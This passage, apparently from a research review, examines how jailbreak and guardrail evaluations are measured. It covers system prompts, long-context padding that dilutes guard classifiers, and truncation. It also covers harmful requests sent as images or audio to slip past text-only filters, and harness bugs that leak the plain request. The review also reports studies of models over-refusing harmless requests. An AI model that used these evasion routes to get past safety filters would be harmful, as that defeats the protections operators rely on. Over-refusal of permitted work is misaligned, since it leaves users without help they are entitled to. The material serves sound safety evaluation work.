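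The search also did not measure false refusals directly. Abdulkadir uses the share of harmless prompts with flagged responses as a stand-in, but refusing a harmless request can lower that share. Without safety instructions, turning on the mild filter lowered the share from 42% to 22%, but by the same reasoning the filter may have refused about 40% of the harmless prompts. A search with this objective could choose a system that refuses nearly everything. Searching configurations automatically is still sensible, but it needs an independent judge, a direct count of refused harmless requests, and a final test on new prompts.

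### When rankings survive a change of setup

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tested three versions of one model, with and without a default system prompt. They used HarmBench requests in plain form and under ten attacks. The table gives the average ASR:

| Version of the model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.5% | 39.3% |
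| After standard training | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| After the modified training they propose | 37.0% | 30.7% |

The default prompt lowered 29 of the 33 individual rates, but the gap between the two training methods stayed at about 5 points. The paper's conclusion that the modified training works better therefore holds in both setups.

The ranking of the attacks was less stable. Against the version with standard training, a genetic search over prompts ranked fourth without the system prompt, at 51.0%, and first with it, at 50.75%. It moved up because the three attacks that had ranked above it lost between 4 and 10 points.

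Large differences between models are more likely to persist when the system prompt changes. Among the ten open models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on the same 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. At an average c, a model with the lowest d′ would refuse 52% of harmful requests and 18% of harmless ones, while a model with the highest would refuse 86% and 3%. Switching between families of system prompts had a much smaller effect on average, but some individual prompts had extreme effects. In the test by Helm and colleagues, a single model's results ranged from 22% to 80%, which is wide enough to reverse many rankings if each model gets a different prompt.

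Whether models should get the same system prompt depends on what the test is meant to measure. A buyer choosing between finished products should test each with its own system prompt and filters, and compare both bypasses and false refusals. A researcher who wants to know which model has better safety training should give all of them the same system prompt, formatted with each model's own chat template, and repeat the test with several prompts. The harness that gives Llama 2 a long safety text and Vicuna two sentences about a helpful assistant can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

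## How does context length change the result?

Bypass tests mostly use short prompts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) uses 17 public safety collections whose average prompt lengths range from 8 to 182 words. But users of deployed systems paste in whole reports, code files and long conversations. Extra text of this kind makes guard classifiers miss much more harmful content. Its effect on a target model's refusals varies, and some models refuse more.

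### Four variables that change together

Suppose one test uses a 50-word harmful request as the whole prompt, and another puts the same request in the middle of a 5,000-word report. The second prompt is 100 times as long, the harmful share has dropped from 100% to 1%, and the request is far from both ends of the text. If the longer text is a 20-message conversation instead of a report, the number of turns also changes. A tester who gets a higher attack success rate (ASR) with the longer prompt can't tell which of these differences caused the increase.

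Input length, the share of harmful text, its position, and the number of turns could each weaken a guardrail. Developers train guard classifiers almost entirely on short text, so a very long input differs from their training data whatever it contains. When only a small share of the input is harmful, the model has little evidence of harm among a lot of harmless material. Models also often make poorer use of the middle of a long text than of its ends. The chat template marks each message separately, and a filter that reads only the latest message never processes the whole of a request that a user has spread over several.

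Testers can separate these effects by changing one variable at a time. Moving a request within a text of fixed length changes only its position. Splitting the same text into more messages changes only the number of turns, apart from adding some markers. Length and share are harder to separate because adding harmless text always changes both.

### Truncation

A filter's context window can be much shorter than the target model's. Suppose the filter can read 8,000 tokens, the target model can read 128,000, and a user sends 40,000. The software might pass the filter only the first 8,000 tokens, a fifth of what the model reads, so a request near the end would go unchecked. If it passes the last 8,000 instead, the beginning goes unchecked. It could also split the text into pieces or return an error.

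Short prompts can't reveal truncation, because they always fit in the filter's window. On long prompts, the filter may never have received the harmful part, so a high bypass rate doesn't prove that it judged badly. A tester can check for truncation by moving one plainly harmful request to different positions in a prompt longer than the window. If the filter catches the request up to a certain point and never after it, truncation is the likely cause. Truncation can also make a judge with a short window miss part of a long response.

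Chen and colleagues name context-window limits as a possible cause of some of the losses they measured, but they didn't test truncation separately.

### Guard classifiers on long inputs

Chen and colleagues placed short harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and had guard classifiers label the full text. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and the longest had roughly 44,000 tokens at the usual ratio of about four tokens to three words. The study covers 13 open classifiers, two of which were tested in both a strict and a loose setting, giving 15 sets of results.

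On average, the share of harmful inputs detected fell by 50 percentage points, from 73% to 23%. The text of the paper reports that recognition of harmless inputs fell by 1.3 points, but the 15 values in its results table average to a *rise* of 1.3. The change is small either way, though the average conceals large changes in individual classifiers:

| Guard classifier | Harmful detected, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless recognised, 256 → 32,768 words |
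|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% → 77.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% → 98.3% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% → 85.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% → 100.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% → 56.9% |

Better recognition of harmless text doesn't mean better judgement here, because ShieldGemma labelled everything safe at 32,768 words. It was right about every harmless input but missed every harmful one. The paper describes the decline in detection as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every classifier. Nemotron Guard V2 did worse at 4,096 words than at 32,768.

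Formatting errors are another explanation for WildGuard's figures. At the longest length, 39.7% of its outputs did not follow the required format, so the researchers' software could not read a verdict from them. The researchers scored every such output as wrong, which means a missed detection if the input was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. Three other classifiers had the same problem in 6.5% to 36.0% of their outputs.

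No real system would make both errors, because its operator has to choose whether to block text or let it through when the filter's output is unreadable. The published percentages imply that at least 820 of WildGuard's 2,200 harmful inputs at that length produced unreadable outputs. A system that blocked text in those cases would have stopped at least 37% of the harmful inputs, not 0.1%. A system that let it through would have missed nearly all the harmful inputs, but would have wrongly blocked fewer harmless ones than the table suggests. Testers should therefore report the number of unreadable outputs separately and state how the deployed system handles them.

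### How much of the loss is dilution

To separate length from harmful share, Chen and colleagues compared two sets of inputs. One set surrounds each harmful sample with harmless text, so the harmful share shrinks as the input grows. The other fills the whole input with copies of the harmful sample, so the input grows but stays entirely harmful. The results below average the 13 classifiers, with each one counted once:

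| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Harmful sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for 17.9 points of the loss and dilution for the remaining 33.0, or about two thirds. That supports the paper's conclusion that dilution is the main cause, but the split is approximate. Repeating a sample gives the classifier many chances to detect it, which may hide some of the loss caused by length. Repetition also removes the effect of position by placing harmful text throughout the input, so the 33.0 points attributed to dilution include any loss from missing harmful text in the middle.

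Classifiers detected harmful prompts more often at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. At 32,768 words, detection at the very end of the prompt dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. This drop is consistent with some classifiers truncating the end of the input, but unreadable outputs also affected results at that length.

The researchers also examined the internals of six of the classifiers. A language model weighs the tokens in its input by dividing a fixed total, called attention, among them, so more filler tends to leave less attention for the harmful part. That part's share of attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". When the researchers raised the attention that selected parts of the model paid to the harmful text,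 detection improved by up to 6.4 points. This supports dilution as a cause, but the gain is small compared with the drop in detection on longer inputs.

The same six classifiers also lost between 33 and 41 points when the filler was real chat logs, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text. All these inputs are artificial combinations of a sample and unrelated text, whereas a harmful passage in a real document is usually related in some way to the text around it. Filler on the same topic as the sample raised detection by 1.7 to 4.5 points compared with random filler.

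An operator can counter dilution by splitting a long input into pieces and blocking the whole input if the classifier flags any piece. For inputs of 32,768 words, using 512-word pieces raised the classifier's score from 40 to 78 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed detections and false alarms. But splitting gave each harmless input 64 chances to trigger a false alarm, and 35% of harmless inputs did. With 64-word pieces, each had 512 chances, and 75% triggered one. The rate might be even higher for ordinary documents, because the researchers had already removed any filler that guard classifiers flagged. A test of a filter on long inputs should state whether the system splits them and, if so, the size of the pieces.

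### Refusals by the target model

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 unsafe instructions, each paired with a related document (5,424 words on average). GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the instructions alone and 40.4% with the documents. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

Part of each drop comes from the counting rule. With a document, the model had to respond safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, instead of only once. If GPT-4o had stayed at 73.7% in each arrangement, and the two responses were independent, it would have passed both only 54% of the time. The rule could therefore explain up to 19 of its 33 lost points, though probably fewer, because a model that responds safely in one arrangement is likely to do so in the other. Llama's 61-point drop is much too large for the rule alone to explain.

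In a separate test on 200 of the longer cases, Lu and colleagues varied the amount of context. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe when given 500 words of context, but hardly changed when given more. Because the shorter versions kept the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic, Lu and colleagues suggest that relevance affects the GPT-4o models more than length does. Another of their tests, which held length constant, supports this. All four models were least safe when the context was relevant, and the difference was larger for the GPT-4o models.

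The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, all of them newer except GPT-4o mini, on 100 harmful objectives. In one condition the context stated the objective outright. In three others, the model had to infer it from separate pieces of information. The researchers added no other text, or enough to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses, with the three inferred conditions averaged:

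| Model | Stated, no added text → 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% → 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% → 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% → 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
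| Qwen3-Next 80B (thinking) | 100% → 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |

On average, safety scores fell 45 points when models had to infer the objective, before any text was added, and another 13 points when text was added. Almost all of that 13-point drop had happened by 16,000 tokens. A tester who used only stated requests would have concluded that length barely matters for most of these models, and would have missed the 51-point fall for GPT-oss-120b. Qwen3-Next became safer with added text, so the average doesn't predict how added text will affect any one model.

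These percentages make the models look safer than a lower cutoff would, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top score of 5 for fulfilling the harmful objective. A partly harmful answer with a score of 4 counted as safe.

The size of the length effect also depended on reasoning effort, a setting that many papers leave out. Users can choose how much GPT-oss-120b reasons before it answers. At low effort, its share of safe responses to inferred objectives fell 60 points, from 72% with no added text to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, it fell 29 points, from 92% to 63%.

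### When a refusal is only confusion

Long inputs can also make a model refuse more. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful and harmless tasks that required software tools, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, either to about 10% according to the paper's abstract or to half its original rate according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the input neared the model's maximum length, then jumped. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout.

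With padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but results on harmless tasks suggest that refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety here. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, where it could no longer do the work, harmful or not. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals.

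The comparison of padding types and positions used task scores, not refusals. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction as padding and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Padding after the task lowered scores more than padding before it. These choices could change how much harm an agent appears able to do, even if its safety training stays the same.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, provides direct evidence that length alone can produce refusals. Eliav asked models questions about a fictional world described in the context. The questions were harmless, but some contained false assumptions. The refusal rate rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% near the models' length limits.

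A refusal of this kind stops harmful content, but it is not a reliable safeguard. An attacker can get around it by sending a shorter prompt, and a developer can accidentally remove it by making the model better at reading long texts.

The measure d′, introduced earlier for system prompts, shows the difference. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones at a short context length, and 80% and 50% at a long one. The share of harmful requests it fails to refuse has halved, from 40% to 20%, but d′ has fallen from 2.3 to 0.8 because the model has become much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

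A model that answers harmful requests in a long context may have lost track of the content, or it may have understood everything and still failed to refuse. As a control, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless objectives to infer in the same way. It inferred 95% to 100% of them correctly at every length, so difficulty in combining the information can't explain why only 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe at 64,000 tokens.

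### Which lengths and controls to include

A test at one short length can't show whether a filter processes all of a long input, or how quickly detection declines as inputs get longer. It also can't reliably rank two filters. At 256 words, WildGuard detected slightly more harmful inputs than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (86% against 84%), but at 4,096 words WildGuard detected 14% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detected 81%.

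Testers should choose context lengths that match the deployment. A reasonable set includes the request alone, the request with a few hundred words added, the request with several thousand words added, and the longest input the system accepts. The few-hundred-word test is useful because GPT-4o's safety had already dropped at 500 words. If the filter has a shorter window than the target model, the tester should add one length just below that window and one just above. Lengths are more useful in tokens than in words, because context windows are measured in tokens and the ratio of tokens to words varies by language.

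Tests should use the same requests at every length, so that a change in the results can't come from different requests. Harmless requests need the same padding as harmful ones, and the report should include how often the system refused the harmless requests and how often it completed them correctly. For a filter, testing inputs filled with repeated harmful text helps separate the effect of length from the effect of diluting the harmful text. For a target model, comparing relevant and irrelevant context of equal length is useful.

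Testing every combination of five lengths, three positions and two kinds of context creates 30 conditions, so trying 100 requests once in each takes 3,000 attempts. A smaller test can vary position and content only at the shortest and longest padded lengths, and use one fixed arrangement for the lengths in between.

None of these four studies of harmful content varied the number of turns while keeping the text the same, so its effect needs a separate test. Chen and colleagues used real conversations as filler, which changed the content of the text but not the number of messages the system received. A tester can send the same text once as a single message and once as a conversation, and log what the filter received at each turn.

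## Do results carry over between text, images and audio?

Results for text often don't carry over to images or audio. A filter that blocks every harmful request in a text test may block none of them when a user sends the same words as an image. The target model's own refusals usually carry over better, but on most models they weaken when a request combines several of these formats.

### Why channels differ

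Multimodal models have more than one input channel, such as text, images, audio or video. They usually have separate encoders for images and sound, which convert pixels or sound waves into the kind of numbers the language model works with. The numbers for a sentence shown in an image differ from those for the same sentence typed, so a model that learned to refuse typed requests may not refuse the same requests in an image.

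Developers also have less safety training data for some channels. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) found suitable training datasets for text and for images paired with text, but none for audio or video (*Omni-SafetyBench*).

Filters can differ even more. If an operator puts a text filter in front of a model and later adds image uploads, the filter may still receive only the typed part of each prompt. A separate image filter doesn't fully solve this, because harm can come from the combination of text and image. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I want to fly" next to a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicidal intent.

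A developer's written policy can also set different rules for each channel. It might allow a model to discuss a named person in text but not to identify a stranger from a photo, or to read a speech aloud but not in a real person's voice. A tester who applied the text rules everywhere would mark some correct refusals as errors. Benchmarks tend to use one set of rules for all channels. For example, *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ten risk categories to text, images, audio and video, so its results can't show whether a system follows rules specific to one channel.

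### The same words as text and as a picture

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench through three guard classifiers, first as typed text and then as pictures of the same words. The only text sent with each picture was a fixed sentence asking the model to answer the question in the image. Two of the classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, accept only text, while the third, GuardReasoner-VL, also accepts images.

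They repeated the test with 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious. The table shows how many of each 100 the classifiers blocked:

| Guard classifier | Harmful, text → image | Suspicious-looking but harmless, text → image | Ordinary harmless, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 → 0 | 78 → 0 | 13 → 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
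| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 → 99 | 76 → 81 | 14 → 11 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict on all 300 images because the test software removed the image before calling the filter. Both filters received the same harmless sentence every time, so a more accurate text filter would also have scored zero. Without the harmless prompts, a reader might conclude that the two filters are bad at recognising harm in images, but a filter that judged images badly would probably still flag a few of them, rightly or wrongly.

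A filter can give the same verdict on every sample even when it receives the input. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts images, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues it labelled every image-only sample safe, apparently because it was built for conversations that combine images and text. Its accuracy was 56% to 75% on three collections because that share of the samples was safe. To find the cause of a constant verdict, a tester needs a log of what the filter received. Zhang and colleagues had that information for their own setup, and they don't extend their claim to hosted filters they can't inspect or to systems that extract the text from an image before filtering it.

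The number of harmful responses that get through depends on the target model. Without a filter, Pixtral 12B gave harmful responses to 60 of the 100 pictured requests. It gave 59 and 61 with the two text-only filters, and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL. InternVL3 8B gave only 8 without a filter, so the text-only filters' failure to cover images made little difference. On their own, the models also refused typed and pictured requests at different rates, especially Pixtral, which gave harmful responses to 45 of the typed requests and 60 of the pictured ones.

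### Separating blocks from refusals

When one of these filters blocks a request, its preset message takes the place of the target model's response. No request can therefore be both blocked and refused, so testers can count the two separately. They find the blocks by searching for the exact preset message, and a judge identifies refusals among the remaining responses. The guard's share of all refusals is then:

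guard's share = blocks / (blocks + refusals by the target model)

Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral. Besides the pictured requests, they used typed requests disguised in two ways, with 100 requests per condition:

| What WildGuard received | Blocks | Refusals by the target model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in the image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
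| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The situations in the top two rows could occur with a deployed filter, but the one in the bottom row can occur only in a test, through an error described below. The split was almost the same when the researchers collected the data for the disguised requests again.

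The requests in images were plain, while the typed ones were disguised, so the paper is not quite right to describe the three settings as differing only in what the guard reads. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain requests when they arrived as text. It blocked none of them when they were moved into an image, and fewer than half when they were disguised but kept as text.

The total number of refusals doesn't show whether the guardrail or the target model refused. When requests were presented as images, InternVL3 with GuardReasoner-VL refused 100 out of 100, and InternVL3 with a text-only filter refused 91. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, while the text-only filter produced none of the 91. With Pixtral behind the same text-only filter, refusals dropped to about 35, which an operator who credited the filter with the 91 refusals might not expect when switching target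 models.

The guard's share is the percentage of refusals that came from the filter. It doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented, because the target model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. In one condition, WildGuard blocked 28 disguised requests, which was 45% of the refusals, but harmful responses from InternVL3 fell only from 57 to 48. To measure prevented harm, a tester has to run the same requests without the filter. A share of zero doesn't mean the system is unsafe, since the target model may be refusing nearly everything by itself.

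The method works only for filters that replace the response with a preset message. A defence that rewrites the prompt leaves no such message to count. Outside testers may not know the exact message, although Zhang and colleagues cite a study that distinguished blocks from refusals quite accurately using response times, status codes and writing style.

### When the harness gives away the plain request

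For each disguised attack, a benchmark has to store both the disguised prompt, which goes to the system, and the original request, which the judge needs to decide whether the response fulfils it. If the harness passes the original request to the defence by mistake, the defence receives the text that the attacker has hidden, which no deployed filter has access to.

This error produced the 99% in the table. WildGuard blocked 98 of the 100 requests because it was checking plain harmful text, which it handles well. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1%, but it would have been between 25% and 48% with a filter that checked the disguised prompts.

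The error also affected ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. ECSO prompts the target model to check whether its own answer is harmful. If the output is yes, ECSO has the model describe the image in words and answer again with the description in place of the image. These checks run only when the prompt includes an image, so Zhang and colleagues switched them on by attaching an unrelated image to disguised text requests.

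On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 63 percentage points, from 68% to 5%. But the harness had been inserting the plain request into ECSO's later steps. When the researchers inserted the disguised prompt instead, the ASR fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

They had collected the two results on different dates, so changes in the hosted model may explain part of the gap. When they ran both versions in the same period, the corrected version gave a drop of 11 points, still not significant. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but most of the original 63 points came from the error. The correction mattered less on some other models. GPT-4o mini still showed a significant drop of 28 points in the repeat, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had shown about the same benefit with either text (24 and 27 points).

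To find out why the plain request helped so much, the researchers gave it to one step of ECSO at a time. Giving it to the step where the model checks whether its answer is harmful made no significant difference, although they had predicted that it would help there. With one of the two disguises, giving it only to the last step, where the model writes a new answer, lowered the ASR from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 (half of the full effect) and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral (all of it). In that step, the model was answering a plain harmful request, which it often refused, so the harness was no longer testing the disguised attack. With the other disguise, the full effect was smaller and no single step accounted for it.

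The error doesn't inflate every defence's results. SemanticSmooth paraphrases a prompt several times and picks one of the resulting responses by a vote. The plain request reached only the voting step, and the ASR changed by at most 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the code of four other harnesses and a widely used image benchmark. The benchmark stores the two texts next to each other without marking which is which, so a programmer could easily pick the wrong one. They found no published figure inflated by the error, apart from their own ECSO results. They recommend storing the two texts in separate, clearly documented fields, as one of the harnesses already does. A tester can also log the text that reaches each step of the defence and check that the plain request appears only in the judge's input.

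### An extra image can change the result

Attaching an image can change how a model treats a text request even if the image adds no information. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to harmless prompts, with no defence in place, refusals rose from 20% to 79% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4% to 20% on GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate on disguised harmful requests changed by no more than 9 points on any of the five hosted models, so the image did not make them clearly safer.

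The effect also depended on the image. A blank white image raised refusals on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62%, compared with 79% for the unrelated image. The unrelated image had almost no effect on InternVL3 and Pixtral. A test that attaches images to harmful requests therefore also needs harmless requests with the same images.

In another test, the system prompt told the model to check each request for hidden harm. With these instructions, one kind of disguised request had an ASR of 7% on GPT-4o mini, which rose to 43% when the prompt also included a picture of the same disguised text. Without the instructions, the ASR was 58% with text alone and 52% with the added picture, so the picture mostly cancelled the effect of the instructions rather than making the attack itself stronger. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ASR with the instructions was 16% with text alone and 15% with the added picture. A system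 prompt that works well in text may thus protect one model in both text and images, and another only in text.

### When a model doesn't understand the request

A model that can't understand a spoken request is unlikely to give a harmful answer to it. An ordinary attack success rate counts this failure as safety, much as it does when a long context confuses a model.

Suppose a model understands all 100 harmful requests when they are typed and answers 20 of them harmfully, but understands only 40 when they are spoken and answers 12 of those harmfully. Its attack success rate is 20% for text and 12% for speech, so speech looks safer. But among the requests it understood, the rate is 20% for text and 30% for speech. If the developer improves the model's speech recognition without changing its safety training, the attack success rate for speech could rise well above that for text.

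Pan and colleagues designed their benchmark around this problem. They started with 972 harmful requests and converted each into 24 versions that use text, images, video and audio, alone or in combination. This gave 23,328 test inputs. For every input, they also asked the model a harmless question about what it perceived. Five language models compared its description with the original text and decided by majority vote whether it had understood. The benchmark then scores only the inputs that the model understood:

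conditional ASR = harmful responses to understood inputs / understood inputs

They tested 11 models, four of them from Google's Gemini family. The table gives the conditional ASR for five of them. "One channel" averages text, images, video and audio on their own, and "three channels" means text and audio with either images or video:

| Model | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
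| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 11% | 21% | 24% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5% | 37% | 37% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18% | 47% | 60% |

VITA-1.5 failed less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on single channels but more than three times as often on combinations. Testing only single channels would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for a product that accepts combined inputs. The requests contained no elaborate jailbreaks, so an attacker could cause these failures with little effort.

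The benchmark also combines the conditional ASR with the conditional refusal rate (CRR), the share of understood inputs that the model explicitly refused:

safety score = (1 − conditional ASR) × (1 + 0.5 × CRR) / 1.5

The published scores for Gemini 3 Pro don't match this formula. With three channels, its conditional ASR of 27.5% and CRR of 63.5% give a score of 0.64, but the paper reports 0.75. Averaging over several versions of each request can't explain a gap that large. The paper also gives Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same overall score of 0.78, although the underlying rates clearly favour Gemini 2.5 Pro.

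The conditional ASR is calculated only on the inputs a model understood, so two models may be scored on different requests. If a weak model understands only the simplest requests, and these are also the easiest to recognise as harmful, its conditional ASR will look too low. A model may also describe an image correctly when asked about it but misread it while following an instruction. The ordinary ASR, which is 12% for speech in the example above, is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how much harm a system causes today. Testers should report both rates, along with the share of inputs the model understood.

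### Guard classifiers on four channels

Wang and colleagues tested filters instead of responses. They collected 183,977 inputs from 37 sources, about 22% of them harmless and more than half of them jailbreaks. They then had 15 models label inputs as safe or unsafe. Seven were general-purpose models and eight were guard classifiers. The table gives the share of harmful inputs that some of them detected:

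| Model used as a filter | Text | Audio | Image | Video | Text, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 86% | 90% | 89% | 42% | 93% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 89% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 95% | 31% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 87% | 99% | 97% | 8% | 98% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 86% | 95% | 93% | 26% | 87% |
| MultiGuard | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

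Most of these filters worked about as well on audio and images as on text, but much worse on video alone. Detection rates were high when video came with other channels (last column), but at least some of those inputs come from the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which repeats the harmful request in the audio. A filter could detect the request there without using the video, so the high rates don't show that these filters can handle video.

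MultiGuard's 98% on video is weak evidence that it recognises harmful videos, because it often flagged inputs by mistake. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of some inputs with a repeated filler word, a blank image, silence or a blank video of the same length, MultiGuard still labelled 55% to 90% of them unsafe, depending on the channel. It also flagged 84% of harmless images that came with an instruction typical of jailbreak datasets, but almost none that came with ordinary questions. It was probably reacting, at least in part, to the wording of the instructions.

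A target model that can't understand a harmful request is usually scored as safe, whereas a filter that can't understand one and labels it safe is scored as having missed it. The filter's score is correct, because the request goes through, but it doesn't show whether the filter failed to perceive the content or misjudged it. The cause of GuardReasoner-Omni's 8% on video is therefore unclear. A filter that labels everything it can't understand as unsafe gets credit it doesn't deserve, which the blank inputs reveal.

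Filters also often missed harm that came only from combining text with an image, as in the rooftop example. On a collection of text-image pairs that are harmless separately but unsafe together, the average detection rate was 39%. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 71% and OmniGuard 7B only 8%. Separate text and image filters would have even less information, since neither would receive the whole request.

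### Does safety training transfer between channels?

The best evidence for transfer comes from Zhu and colleagues, who built OmniGuard. They trained versions of it on safety data from three channels and tested each on the channel they had left out. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful inputs and raises few false alarms:

| Channel tested | Channel included in safety training | Channel left out |
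|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a channel out lowered scores by 1.7 points on average. (The paper's printed averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio.) This small loss suggests that much of what a filter learns about harm doesn't depend on the channel. But the underlying model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four channels before the safety training, so the result doesn't apply to a filter that can't process a channel at all, such as WildGuard with images. Also, one of the two audio tests consists of text prompts read aloud by a speech program, so its content closely resembles the text data.

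Wang and colleagues also found transfer, but with a larger remaining gap. They trained two video-capable models as filters on text, images and audio, but no video. Detection of harmful requests in video alone rose from 13% to 46% for one model and from 15% to 51% for the other. OmniGuard 7B's safety training did include video, and it scored an F1 of 90.9 on one video collection in its makers' tests, but it detected only 26% of the video-only requests in Omni-UBench. A filter's performance on the same channel can therefore vary widely between collections.

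Refusals by a target model show a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 additional safety training and measured its conditional ASR again. The table shows the best result for each type of training data:

| Input | Before training | After training on text | After training on images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Image and text | 62% | 40% | 14% |
| Audio and text | 50% | 27% | 17% |
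| Image, audio and text | 61% | 40% | 20% |

Training on images with text cut the rate of harmful answers to audio requests by two thirds, although the training data contained no audio. Pan and colleagues emphasise the limits of transfer, because training closed more of the safety gap on the channels it covered than on the others. After training on text alone, a text test would have shown a harmful answer rate of 6%, but the same model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the image requests it understood.

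## What must be recorded so that a test can be repeated later?

To repeat an old bypass test, a tester needs a full description of the test and access to the same version of the system. The original testers can write the description, but if the system runs on a company's servers, only the company can preserve that version. Companies also have good reasons to keep changing their systems.

### Why hosted systems are hard to test again

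Testers often request a model by an alias, a general name such as "GPT-4o" that the provider can point to a different dated version (a snapshot) at any time. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues), a survey of security research on language models, adds that providers often update a model without changing its name, sometimes to harden it against attacks.

Open models can also change but keep the same name. In June 2024, Microsoft updated its Phi-3 mini model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The company published benchmark scores for both versions along with the commit ID, a code that identifies the exact files, so a tester can still find out which version a result belongs to.

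When a well-known jailbreak stops working, it is hard to prove that an update is the cause. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried the most popular template from a website that had collected jailbreaks. It worked on 90 of 100 requests with the open model Vicuna 13B and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. But the template also failed every time on Llama 2, which OpenAI doesn't control, so ordinary safety training could also explain the GPT results. Only a dated earlier result on the same GPT versions could show which explanation is right.

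Providers may also run filters that testers can't inspect. When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests disguised as a programming task, Anthropic's interface returned empty responses to between 82% and 93% of them, whatever defence the researchers had added. They attribute this to a content filter. Their judge counted empty responses as refusals, so the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. If Anthropic changed that filter, the ASR could jump even if the model stayed the same. A later tester could recognise the cause only if the first team had kept the empty responses.

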